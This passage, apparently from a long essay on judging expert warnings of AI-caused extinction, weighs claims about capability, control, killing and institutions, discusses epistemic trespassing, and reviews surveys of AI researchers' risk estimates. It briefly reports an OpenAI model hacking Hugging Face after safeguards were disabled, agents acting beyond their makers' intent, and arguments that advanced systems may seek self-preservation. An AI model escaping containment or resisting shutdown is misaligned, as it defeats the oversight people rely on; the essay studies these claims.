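Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, instead treats risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the dangerous event, the exposure is the value of what it threatens, and the vulnerability is how much of that value the event would destroy. Hardly anyone disputes the exposure, which is everyone alive and everyone who might live later. Benthall complains that the hazard is just "AI", which is too imprecise for a discussion of extinction.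 The claims about capability and control describe the hazard more exactly, while the claims about killing and about institutions concern the vulnerability.

People who train the largest models know best how fast capabilities are growing, because they see results before the public does and know which methods have stopped producing improvements. Coxon's experience is relevant to this question. But growth also depends on money, chips and electricity, which economists and hardware engineers understand better. Cognitive scientists may also notice abilities that a system still lacks. Predicting ten years ahead is a separate skill, which someone good at building models may lack.

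The relevant specialists on control are alignment researchers such as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks. Computer security engineers know how software escapes from a sealed environment and how to stop it. Both groups have worked only with existing models, so they are extrapolating when they talk about superintelligence.

Whether an uncontrolled system could kill everyone is largely a question for other professions. Epidemiologists know how far a disease can spread, military planners know what it takes to win a war, and engineers know how long a city can last without power or water. Killing everyone, including people on remote islands and in submarines, is also much harder than killing most people. None of the September warnings came from someone known for work on these subjects.

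Political scientists, regulators, arms control negotiators and investigators of industrial accidents know most about whether institutions would step in. Company staff can add knowledge of how their own employers behave under competitive pressure, which these experts lack. Coxon has worked for two of these companies.

A listener can estimate the probability of the whole warning by giving each of the four claims a probability, assuming each time that the earlier claims are true, and multiplying the four numbers. Giving each claim 56% results in about 10%, which is Hubinger's figure, while giving each 32% results in about 1%. Two well-informed people can therefore differ only moderately on every claim and still differ tenfold on the probability of extinction.

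The multiplication also makes expertise on a single claim more useful to a sceptic than to someone who warns. An engineer who could show that nobody will build superintelligence before 2036 would refute the ten-year warning without knowing any biology. A safety researcher who could show that superintelligence is uncontrollable would establish only one of the four claims. But the sceptic's evidence has to be strong, because if the listener who started at 10% lowers her probability for one claim from 56% to 30%, she still ends up at about 5%.

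### Too far from AI, or too close to it

About a decade ago, critics said that the people warning about AI were too far from the subject. Stephen Hawking was a physicist, Elon Musk a businessman and Nick Bostrom a philosopher. In his 2015 essay *AI Researchers on AI Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that critics had first said only cranks on the internet were afraid of AI. Then, when Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates said they were worried too, critics replied that real AI researchers knew better. Alexander responded by listing AI researchers who shared the worry, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

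In 2026 the people giving the warnings are AI researchers, and critics say their knowledge is narrow. The journalist Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, writes that many of them know little about the world outside computing, and that they talk about intelligence and self-awareness while knowing little or nothing of the sciences that have long studied both.

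Critics can be right both that Hawking had no special knowledge of how to build or control AI and that Hubinger has none, as far as anyone has shown, of epidemics or governments. But if engineering knowledge does not qualify a researcher to say that AI will kill everyone, it also did not qualify the researchers who said in 2015 that it wouldn't. A critic who rejected Hawking for knowing no engineering and now rejects Hubinger for knowing only engineering should be able to name someone whose warning he would accept. If he can't, he is objecting to the conclusion rather than to the expertise of the person giving the warning.

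Supporters of the warnings can be just as inconsistent. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that anyone who ignores the experts on AI danger must be a "moron". Someone who defended Bostrom in 2015 by saying that arguments matter more than job titles cannot consistently use job titles to dismiss a sceptical linguist now. People with long experience in AI also disagree about the danger. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, an interview with Lehmann (2026), Kaplan rejects the warnings after a career in the field.

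### What Coxon is in a position to know

Two days after the resignation, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, made the most careful version of the 2026 objection in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He first defended Coxon against false claims about his career, including that he was an entry-level employee. He then distinguished what Coxon can report, which is what many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, from what he can only guess. Marcus sees less reason to believe that those people understand much beyond their technical work.

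He presses this point hardest against the claim that AI could kill everyone. Even if a machine were superintelligent and wanted to take over, he writes, someone would still have to explain how that would kill every human. He has never seen people in this camp explain it well, and thinks they know nothing about how war works. He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt so far, but finds its account of how everyone would die unconvincing.

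A defender of the warnings can reply with a comparison to chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster cannot say which moves will beat him, but he can be nearly certain that he will lose. Similarly, no one can describe in advance exactly how a superintelligence would win, since that would take an equally capable mind. If this is right, a military historian who finds fault with a particular scenario has given very little reason to doubt the danger.

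The reply is a good answer to the demand for a detailed plan, but it only supports the conclusion that humanity would lose, as the beginner would. People could survive that defeat. An argument for extinction also needs a reason why the machine would kill everybody and some idea of whether it physically could. Skill at training models helps little with either, so Marcus is right that Coxon's career adds almost nothing to the extinction claim.

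Marcus's own reassurance has the same weakness. He tells the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that Cooper need not worry about extinction by 2030. Marcus has studied for years how soon superintelligence will arrive and deserves a hearing on that, but he is as much an outsider on war as Coxon. He also says machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. Hubinger's decade runs until 2036, so completely disproving the 2030 scenario would still not cover most of it.

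### How the press confers expertise

The science writer Philip Ball blames journalists more than researchers. He thinks journalists assume that the people who make a technology must know best what it will do. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. But when CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model, an answer Ball says he could have made up without inside knowledge. Ball complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his estimate. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he describes a television interviewer who heard Geoffrey Hinton call that estimate "not unreasonable" and could only respond with shock.

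Ball applies this to optimists as well. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, which Ball says leaves people who develop drugs aghast. Hassabis's expertise in AI does not cover how long clinical trials take, just as Hubinger's does not cover how epidemics end.

The summary above Ball's article goes further and says that working in the industry makes people *less* reliable. But an AI researcher who doesn't know biology is no less reliable than everyone else who doesn't. The researcher would also have to be biased, which is a separate claim. Coxon's answer on CNN contained no secrets, and this made it more useful to viewers because they can check it by looking up what happened to Hugging Face.

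Ball reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell looked into the incident and found that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She also found that operators could have shut the model down at any time if they had been paying attention. This is good evidence that the model was not beyond human control, which weakens one part of the warning. But it supports the claim that institutions may not step in, because it shows that a leading company ran a dangerous test without proper security and failed to watch it.

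Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has a more basic objection to the phrase "AI expert". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use the term for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, match faces and generate text. If she is right, mastering one of these does not make someone knowledgeable about the others, and a journalist who introduces a guest as an AI expert tells viewers very little. Ball quotes her lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

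Her point about the word "AI" is sound, but a safety researcher can avoid the problem by saying which systems he means. Hubinger works on alignment at a company that trains large language models, a much narrower field than everything people call AI. The objection would count more against a face recognition specialist who warned of extinction.

In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) tell worried readers whom to trust instead of the experts on television. They quote Bender and Hanna's book, which calls the evidence for the feared scenarios "thin", or even nonexistent. Their reading list consists of critics of the industry, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the journalist Karen Hao. These writers know a great deal about the companies and their ideology, which is relevant to how the companies will behave. But the list includes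 no book or article that argues for the warnings, so a reader who relied on it would only replace the experts television chose with those Bender and her co-authors chose, and would have no better way to compare the two groups.

### Which systems the warning is about

Cal Newport thinks Hubinger's warning, which Bender finds vague, is really about agents, programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step, carry it out and send back the result. Most agents are harmless. OpenAI scanned records of tens of millions of interactions by coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. Newport says the dangerous kind has hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few limits on what it may execute, and days to run without supervision. He compares equipping such agents to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He argues that companies could stop making them more powerful with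 almost no loss of revenue.

Newport, a computer scientist, makes a useful contribution by treating "AI" as a set of design choices that people can make differently. But he describes the systems behind the summer's break-ins, while Hubinger's post was about superintelligence, for which he said Anthropic has no plan. A safety researcher would answer that the danger lies in systems nobody has built yet, and that companies will keep extending what agents can do unsupervised because that makes the agents more useful. Newport's claim about revenue is also a business forecast, and a computer scientist has no special authority on those.

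Newport thinks the abilities of agents built on language models are too uneven and limited for them to become superintelligent by themselves. His opinion is informed, though it could soon be out of date. He still expects such agents to cause serious harm, so he and Hubinger disagree mainly about how far capabilities will go, a question on which both have relevant training.

### Two sets of tests

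A listener who cannot settle such disagreements herself can look for signs of who is more reliable. Goldman lists five:

- the arguments each expert gives, including how well each answers the other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including degrees and professional positions
- interests and biases
- track record

For the first of these, he suggests watching whether one expert keeps answering the other's evidence while the other never manages to reply. He calls this advantage dialectical superiority. A listener can take it as a sign of better knowledge even without being able to tell whether the answers are correct.

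The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic about ordinary people's judgement. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she proposes that listeners judge a speaker's expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", which roughly means answering criticism and evidence instead of evading them. They then check whether the trustworthy specialists agree. Her scale of expertise runs from laypeople to scientists in other fields, then those with a relevant skill such as statistics, then active researchers in the field, and finally its leaders. Anderson shows that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can make these assessments for climate change.

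Hubinger and Marcus are a fair test of who has expertise on the danger from AI. Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic. Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University and founded a machine learning company that Uber later bought, according to Improve the News.

Marcus does better than Hubinger on published argument in this episode. Hubinger's post gives a probability but no reasoning, whereas Marcus wrote an essay and, a year earlier, a long review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But Marcus was answering Yudkowsky and Soares, not Hubinger, so there has been no real debate in which either man could show that he argues better. Marks and Benton back Hubinger, as does Hinton, who doesn't work at Anthropic. Newport and Ball share much of Marcus's view.

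Hubinger belongs near the top of Anderson's scale on control because he is an active researcher in the field. Marcus has a skill from a neighbouring science that helps him judge AI's capabilities. Both are close to the bottom of the scale on whether AI could kill everyone. Neither has an obvious advantage in judging institutions, though Hubinger can see how one company works.

Hubinger and Marcus have both shown some responsibility. Hubinger publicly admitted that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Marcus defended an opponent against smears and acknowledged the part of Coxon's account that he could believe. Both also have a stake in the debate, since Hubinger works for a company that sells AI and Marcus has a public reputation as a critic of AI. Judging their records of prediction would require comparing their forecasts.

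The tests do not favour either Hubinger or Marcus overall, but they give a listener reason to take Hubinger seriously on control, where Marcus largely agrees with him. Marcus writes that none of the safety work sponsored by those who fear extinction has produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem, which is close to Hubinger's own admission. The tests give the listener little reason to adopt either man's view on whether everyone would die. Anderson's final step does not help with that question either. It works well for climate change because climate scientists agree, but there is no comparable agreement that AI will cause extinction.

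### Judging outside one's field

Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence "epistemic trespassers". His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace. Pauling championed the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them (Ballantyne and Dunning, *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, 2018). Ballantyne thinks we should doubt that trespassers are reliable. Hinton's Nobel Prize counts in his favour when he talks about how neural networks learn, but he is in a similar position to Pauling when he talks about consciousness or human extinction.

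Laypeople can also trespass. Ballantyne and Dunning describe research in which people who lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method were the most likely to be dismissive of scientists, while those who understood the method and its limits were more trusting. The person who tells Coxon that a text prediction model cannot hurt anyone may be trespassing further than Coxon is.

Ballantyne calls questions that fall across several fields hybridized. The essay *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of converting America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which requires expertise in engineering, climatology and other fields. A specialist in only one of them knows more than a layperson but is still trespassing if he answers alone. Whether AI could kill everyone within a decade is also a hybridized question. Hubinger trespasses when he gives a probability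 for the whole question, and so does a sceptic who says the probability is zero.

People from different fields can pool their knowledge, and Ballantyne does not conclude that only polymaths may answer questions that span several fields. On the risk of extinction, a joint assessment by safety researchers, virologists, security engineers and former regulators would deserve more weight than a statement signed by the same number of machine learning researchers, if the members of the joint group could challenge one another.

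The economist Noah Smith raises a difficulty for this approach in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If a group can claim a subject because it got there first, then calling critics trespassers protects the group from correction. Safety researchers might tell Ball that extinction is their field, and epidemiologists might say the same to safety researchers. A more useful test is whether a person's training has helped people judge the claim in question correctly. By that test, an alignment researcher has some expertise on controlling AI, though no group has sole authority over the whole question.

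### Can a novice use the signs at all?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy accepts that Goldman's signs distinguish better experts from worse ones. But he argues that a novice needs expertise to apply them properly, so she ends up trespassing herself, by judging matters outside her own competence.

He argues that judging experts by their dialectical superiority favours whoever has practised debating. A well-prepared industry spokesman will outshine a climate scientist who is not also a skilled debater. Agreement among experts is better evidence, but only if they are sufficiently independent, and climate contrarians know to accuse the majority of groupthink. Scientists properly rely on each other when they work in large teams, accept results they could not reproduce, and drop lines of research because colleagues have dropped them. The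 right amount of reliance varies from field to field, and a novice does not know the field well enough to tell when it is excessive. Counting citations does not solve this, because a paper with few citations may be bad or may have been held back by gatekeepers.

Levy concludes that people use the signs mainly to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. For example, a reader who trusts Anthropic to recognise talent will take Hubinger's job there as a sign of competence, while one who trusts Bender and her co-authors will take it as a sign that he belongs to what they call a "subculture" that believes it is building a machine god. Both readers apply Goldman's test of professional standing correctly by their own standards, and they end up disagreeing more than they did before.

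This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to use the signs to choose between Hubinger and Marcus, but it matters less if the signs are used only to rule people out. Levy agrees that they filter out some unreliable testimony, and a listener doesn't need to know any machine learning to see that Coxon has no training in epidemiology. Dividing the warning into claims helps, because it is much easier to notice that a speaker has never worked on a subject than to rank two people who have. Levy would give up on the novice's problem and work on making trust better placed. That might help the public in the long run, but it offers little to a listener who is already unsure which sources to trust.

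### If nobody is an expert on extinction

One response is that nobody is an expert on extinction from AI. Marshall comes close to this view when he writes that much of the AI world spends its time imagining extinction events that no one really has any idea about.

Definitions of expertise give this view some support. Goldman requires an expert to have a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and be able to use them to answer new questions, so being slightly less wrong than everyone else is not enough. Grundmann illustrates the point with two examples. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his time, even though he did not know that the earth goes round the sun. Franz Gall, who judged people's characters by the shape of their skulls, was never an expert on character, because nobody can competently judge it that way.

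People who estimate the probability of extinction from AI might be in either man's position. They have never been able to check their methods against the event. But specialists know a good deal about full-scale nuclear war even though nobody has seen one, because physicists understand the blast, doctors understand burns and climate scientists understand smoke. Their combined estimate is uncertain but better than a guess. Specialists can divide up the AI question in the same way, though with a greater handicap because superintelligence, unlike nuclear warheads, doesn't exist to be studied.

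Goldman also allows for a weaker kind of expert, who knows the existing evidence and arguments thoroughly but may not have the right answer. Bostrom, Hubinger and Marcus all plausibly qualify. They can tell a listener which objections are old and how the other side responds to them, so that she isn't impressed by a point somebody answered years ago.

If nobody has the stronger kind of expertise, then anyone's verdict on extinction as a whole has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A listener should barely change her estimate on hearing Hubinger's 10% or Marcus telling Cooper not to worry. But she should not conclude that the risk is small, because a lack of experts is not evidence of safety. Marshall avoids that mistake. He tries to ignore talk of what agents want and looks at what the programs did. He finds that they often do things their makers neither predicted nor would accept, so he thinks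 nobody should dismiss the concerns outright.

She can also take advice on each claim separately. Suppose she starts at 32% for each of the four, which multiply to about 1%. If safety researchers persuade her to raise the claim about control to 70%, her estimate of extinction rises to about 2.3%. Even if they made her certain that nobody could control such a system, her estimate would reach only about 3%, unless she also came to think that governments would find it harder to stop. To go much higher, she would need to hear from people who know about epidemics, war and governments.

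## What specialists agree on and where they disagree

Most surveys about AI risk have polled AI researchers. Their answers can show whether Evan Hubinger's fear is common in his profession or limited to a few companies, but they cannot settle whether AI could kill everyone.

### Asking researchers for a probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the best-known survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted in October 2023. They wrote to roughly 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778, or 15%, replied. Several of the organisers worked at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley.

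Each respondent received one of three questions at random. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. The second asked about the same outcome, but only if caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, and 51% gave at least 10%. The third set a limit of 100 years. The median was 5%, and 41% gave at least 10%.

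The second question covers only some of the disasters in the first, so its median should have been lower. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted himself, but the result shows that researchers are not firmly committed to these numbers. The wording also affected their forecasts of when AI will outperform people. They gave a 50% chance that machines would beat humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* only by 2116.

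Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond to the survey. Grace replies in *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 5%, the same as respondents overall. This is a good answer to the suspicion that campaigners produced the figure, but it is also a reason not to treat 5% as the product of expert analysis. The overall median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the expected date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys. Many respondents may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

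Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other disasters, and permanent disempowerment would leave people alive. Hubinger's figure was for AI killing all humans within ten years, a much stronger claim than a 5% answer to a question that includes disempowerment and has no deadline. The survey is also old by AI standards. Grace ran another in 2024 but had not published the results when she answered her critics.

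### Asking researchers what worries them

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for extinction probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

In June and July 2024, researchers sent a survey to 99,516 people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, a rate of 4.3%. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than requesting a probability, and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and the effect on jobs with 7.1%. Only 3.4% named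 existential risk, a category that covers extinction and other irreversible catastrophes.

This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher who puts extinction at 5% can still be most worried about misinformation, which is already here. The size of the group also depends on how one sorts the answers. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, 2.0% superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0% the disempowerment of humans. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Still, the open question has the advantage of not suggesting extinction to respondents, and very few researchers thought of it first.

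Grace gives two reasons for continuing to ask for probabilities. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys proved them wrong. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and many informed guesses are better than one unstated guess. The first reason is stronger because it holds even if the 5% estimate is inaccurate.

Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. In an earlier study, some college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". They gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower than graduates asked in the usual way. Grace doubts that this explains the AI researchers' answers, since someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, but nobody has repeated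 the experiment with AI researchers.

### Newer and broader panels

Surveys that include professions besides AI research have covered catastrophes smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, including AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. Of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track, 20% took part. Other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks.

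The organisers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, give their reasons, see how the others answered and may then revise their own answers. Three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Assuming companies and governments took no additional measures, they gave the worst level, "catastrophic", an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the risks. The average was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming practical, affordable precautions, both averages fell to about 12%, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

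These alarming figures are estimates of catastrophe, not extinction, which the organisers did not ask about. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as the worldwide collapse of democracy, so a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count. The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, which may be the ones they fear most. Seeing each other's answers helped them clear up misunderstandings but made their final answers less independent. Even after three rounds, they disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was.

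The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, used a much higher threshold when it asked a panel for the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives the answers from May and June 2026. The median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI is still merely a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

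A listener therefore needs to know what pace of progress each specialist expects before comparing their estimates of the danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found in the spring that experts and superforecasters had both raised their forecasts of AI's impact over the previous nine months. But Hubinger's estimate is well above this panel's median even if progress is rapid. In that case the median expert gives a 5% chance to a disaster by 2050 that most people would survive, whereas Hubinger gives more than 10% to one by 2036 that nobody would survive.

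### Do people worry more when they know more?

Safety researchers often say that sceptics have not studied the problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether people who know more about the problem are more concerned about it. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

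The specialists' opinions formed two clusters. People in the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

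Most participants (78% in Field's summary, 77% in his detailed results) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that a risk deserves professional attention and that other people exaggerate it, so the 78% cannot all be counted as supporters of Hubinger.

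Field also asked participants how well they knew certain ideas from safety research. One was scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Another was instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal will tend to seek things such as its own survival because they help it reach that goal. About 63% had never heard of this idea or knew only its name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

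Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, more sceptics would be worried if they read more of it. But familiarity and concern would also be correlated if people who already feared AI were the ones who chose to study it. A poll would also find that people who know the technical terms of astrology are more likely to believe in it, but nobody would conclude that astronomers reject astrology because they haven't studied it enough.

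Some evidence supports the second reading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of people attending an event at Harvard. Before the event, their average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was already 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. In Field's sample, most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship he was taking part in. Such a group could produce much of the correlation even if knowledge had changed no one's mind.

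Field's own experiment does little to settle whether exposure to the arguments creates concern. He had participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one a news article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. This is slight evidence that exposure does not create concern, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, and reading an excerpt for a few minutes is a poor substitute for studying a field. A better test would measure people's concern before and after a long course on AI safety, with places assigned by lottery.

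Until someone runs that test, the correlation should hardly change a listener's estimate of the danger, since she would expect to see it whether or not the danger is real. The correlation does help her decide whom to question. A sceptic who has never heard of instrumental convergence has probably not considered one of the main arguments he is rejecting. The safety researchers in Field's sample knew somewhat less than their colleagues about harder concepts in ordinary machine learning, which may affect their predictions of what current methods can achieve.

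### One set of answers, three averages

Even when specialists answer exactly the same question, the method used to combine their estimates can change the headline figure. Suppose five specialists put extinction risk over the same period at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean is 23%. A third method, the geometric mean of the odds, converts each probability to odds (0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9), multiplies the five together, takes the fifth root (0.065), and converts this back to a probability of about 6%.

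The median is the right way to report what a typical specialist thinks. It is also the safest when some answers may be careless or meant as a protest, because one absurd number can hardly move it. But it leaves out most of the information in the answers. If the two most worried specialists both changed their answers to 99%, the median would still be 5%.

The mean is defensible if the listener thinks that only one of the five understands the problem but she has no idea which. She should then give each answer a one-in-five chance of being right, which gives her an overall estimate of 23%. The person who said 90% contributes 18 of those 23 points. If she has reason to think that he is the least reliable of the five, she should give his answer less weight.

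The geometric mean of odds is more suitable if all five are competent and are making different errors in weighing much the same evidence. A move from 1% to 0.1% is a large change, and it lowers the geometric mean noticeably but barely changes the arithmetic mean. If all five learned something that multiplied their odds by 5, the combined odds would also be multiplied by exactly 5. The weakness of this method is that it does not discount extreme confidence. If the most sceptical specialist had said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the result would fall from 6% to 1.6%, and if he had said zero, it would be zero whatever the other four thought.

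None of the three methods adds up independent evidence. If two specialists start at 2% and each finds separate evidence as strong as the warnings in the earlier example, both will arrive at 9%. All three methods then give 9%, although the combined evidence justifies 34%. The 9% figure is correct if both estimates rest on the same evidence.

The choice between median and mean affects headlines. On the first AI Impacts question, the same 1,321 answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A sceptic can accurately report that the typical AI researcher thinks extinction or something like it is very unlikely, and a campaigner can accurately report that researchers on average put the chance at about one in six. Saeri and colleagues report means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, which makes their results even harder to compare.

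Some estimates should not be averaged or otherwise combined, because they are probabilities of different events. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) lists three such estimates, including Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

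### What the disputes are about

A listener who knows why specialists disagree can look for the evidence that would change the specialists' minds. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments that guests made in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and traced each contradiction to the premises that caused it.

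About 40% of these root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. Only 19% were about present or past facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of specialists. People also often leave their values unstated, though the researchers tried to recover unstated premises. The researchers also note that opposing experts who spent months discussing the question reached a similar diagnosis.

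Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the danger of extinction from AI is close to zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has put it at 99%. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually, so that people can correct mistakes and defensive AI can keep up with hostile AI. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks the first serious failure could be the last. Evidence on how suddenly capabilities appear and how well defences keep pace bears directly on this dispute.

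In a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level ability across all kinds of task. O'Donovan and colleagues, who summarise that survey, found in their own survey that 51% of respondents thought such AI was inevitable and 24% did not. Specialists can hold both views if they expect someone to invent better methods. But the 2025 answers predate the models of 2026, so sceptics who rely on them should check whether the respondents still hold those views.

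Other disputes concern standards of evidence, for which Koçak and colleagues have no separate category. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy replies that this record is little guide to a disaster that can happen only once. Koçak and colleagues class this as a dispute about facts, but the two men could agree on every historical case and still disagree about what the cases prove. One participant in Field's survey complained that a warning he had read offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another thought that nobody with a scientific mind would extrapolate from a trend. Safety researchers answer that direct evidence of extinction would come too late to use. Both sides have to extrapolate, though, and someone who rejects every projection of rapid progress on principle has no better grounds for predicting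 that progress will stall.

People can also disagree about priorities while agreeing on the probabilities. Of two researchers who both put the chance of extinction at 5%, one may think this outweighs everything else, while the other works on misinformation because she can do something about it now. Better forecasts would not settle their disagreement. The argument between O'Donovan's team and Grace is partly about priorities, since O'Donovan's team wants policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public.

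### How this compares with the consensus on climate change

Reviews of the scientific literature have repeatedly found that about 97% or more of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. No survey has found nearly as much agreement that AI will cause extinction, or that it won't.

Most AI researchers accept some weaker claims. In the 2023 survey, 58% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction at 5% or more, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Large majorities thought more immediate dangers deserved substantial or extreme concern, including false information (86%) and dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses (73%).

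Most AI researchers do not think catastrophe is the likely result. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, and 55% said that people's concerns about future risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They were divided on slowing down, with 35% saying that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future and 39% saying the same of faster progress. Most consider the risk of extinction worth taking seriously, so campaigners who say that researchers expect extinction are wrong, as are sceptics who say that researchers dismiss the risk.

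The climate consensus also concerns a different kind of question. Scientists measured warming that had already happened and traced its cause through several independent lines of evidence, including the physics of greenhouse gases, satellite readings and ice cores. The closest equivalent in AI would be agreement about what existing systems do, such as whether they deceive their users or break out of tests. Whether AI will kill everyone is more like the question of whether global warming will destroy civilisation, on which climate scientists have no 97% consensus either.

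## Self-selection, money and sincerity among those who warn

Safety researchers tend to give higher estimates of extinction risk than other people in AI. They may know more about the danger, but they might give the same estimates even if the danger were tiny, because people who already fear AI are the most likely to become safety researchers, and employers, donors and friends may reward them for staying afraid.

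### Who goes into safety work

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers each estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone this century. They all do their best, but the evidence is hard to interpret and their answers vary widely. The table shows how their answers might be distributed, depending on how great the danger really is.

| Estimate | Researchers, if the danger is small | Researchers, if the danger is large |
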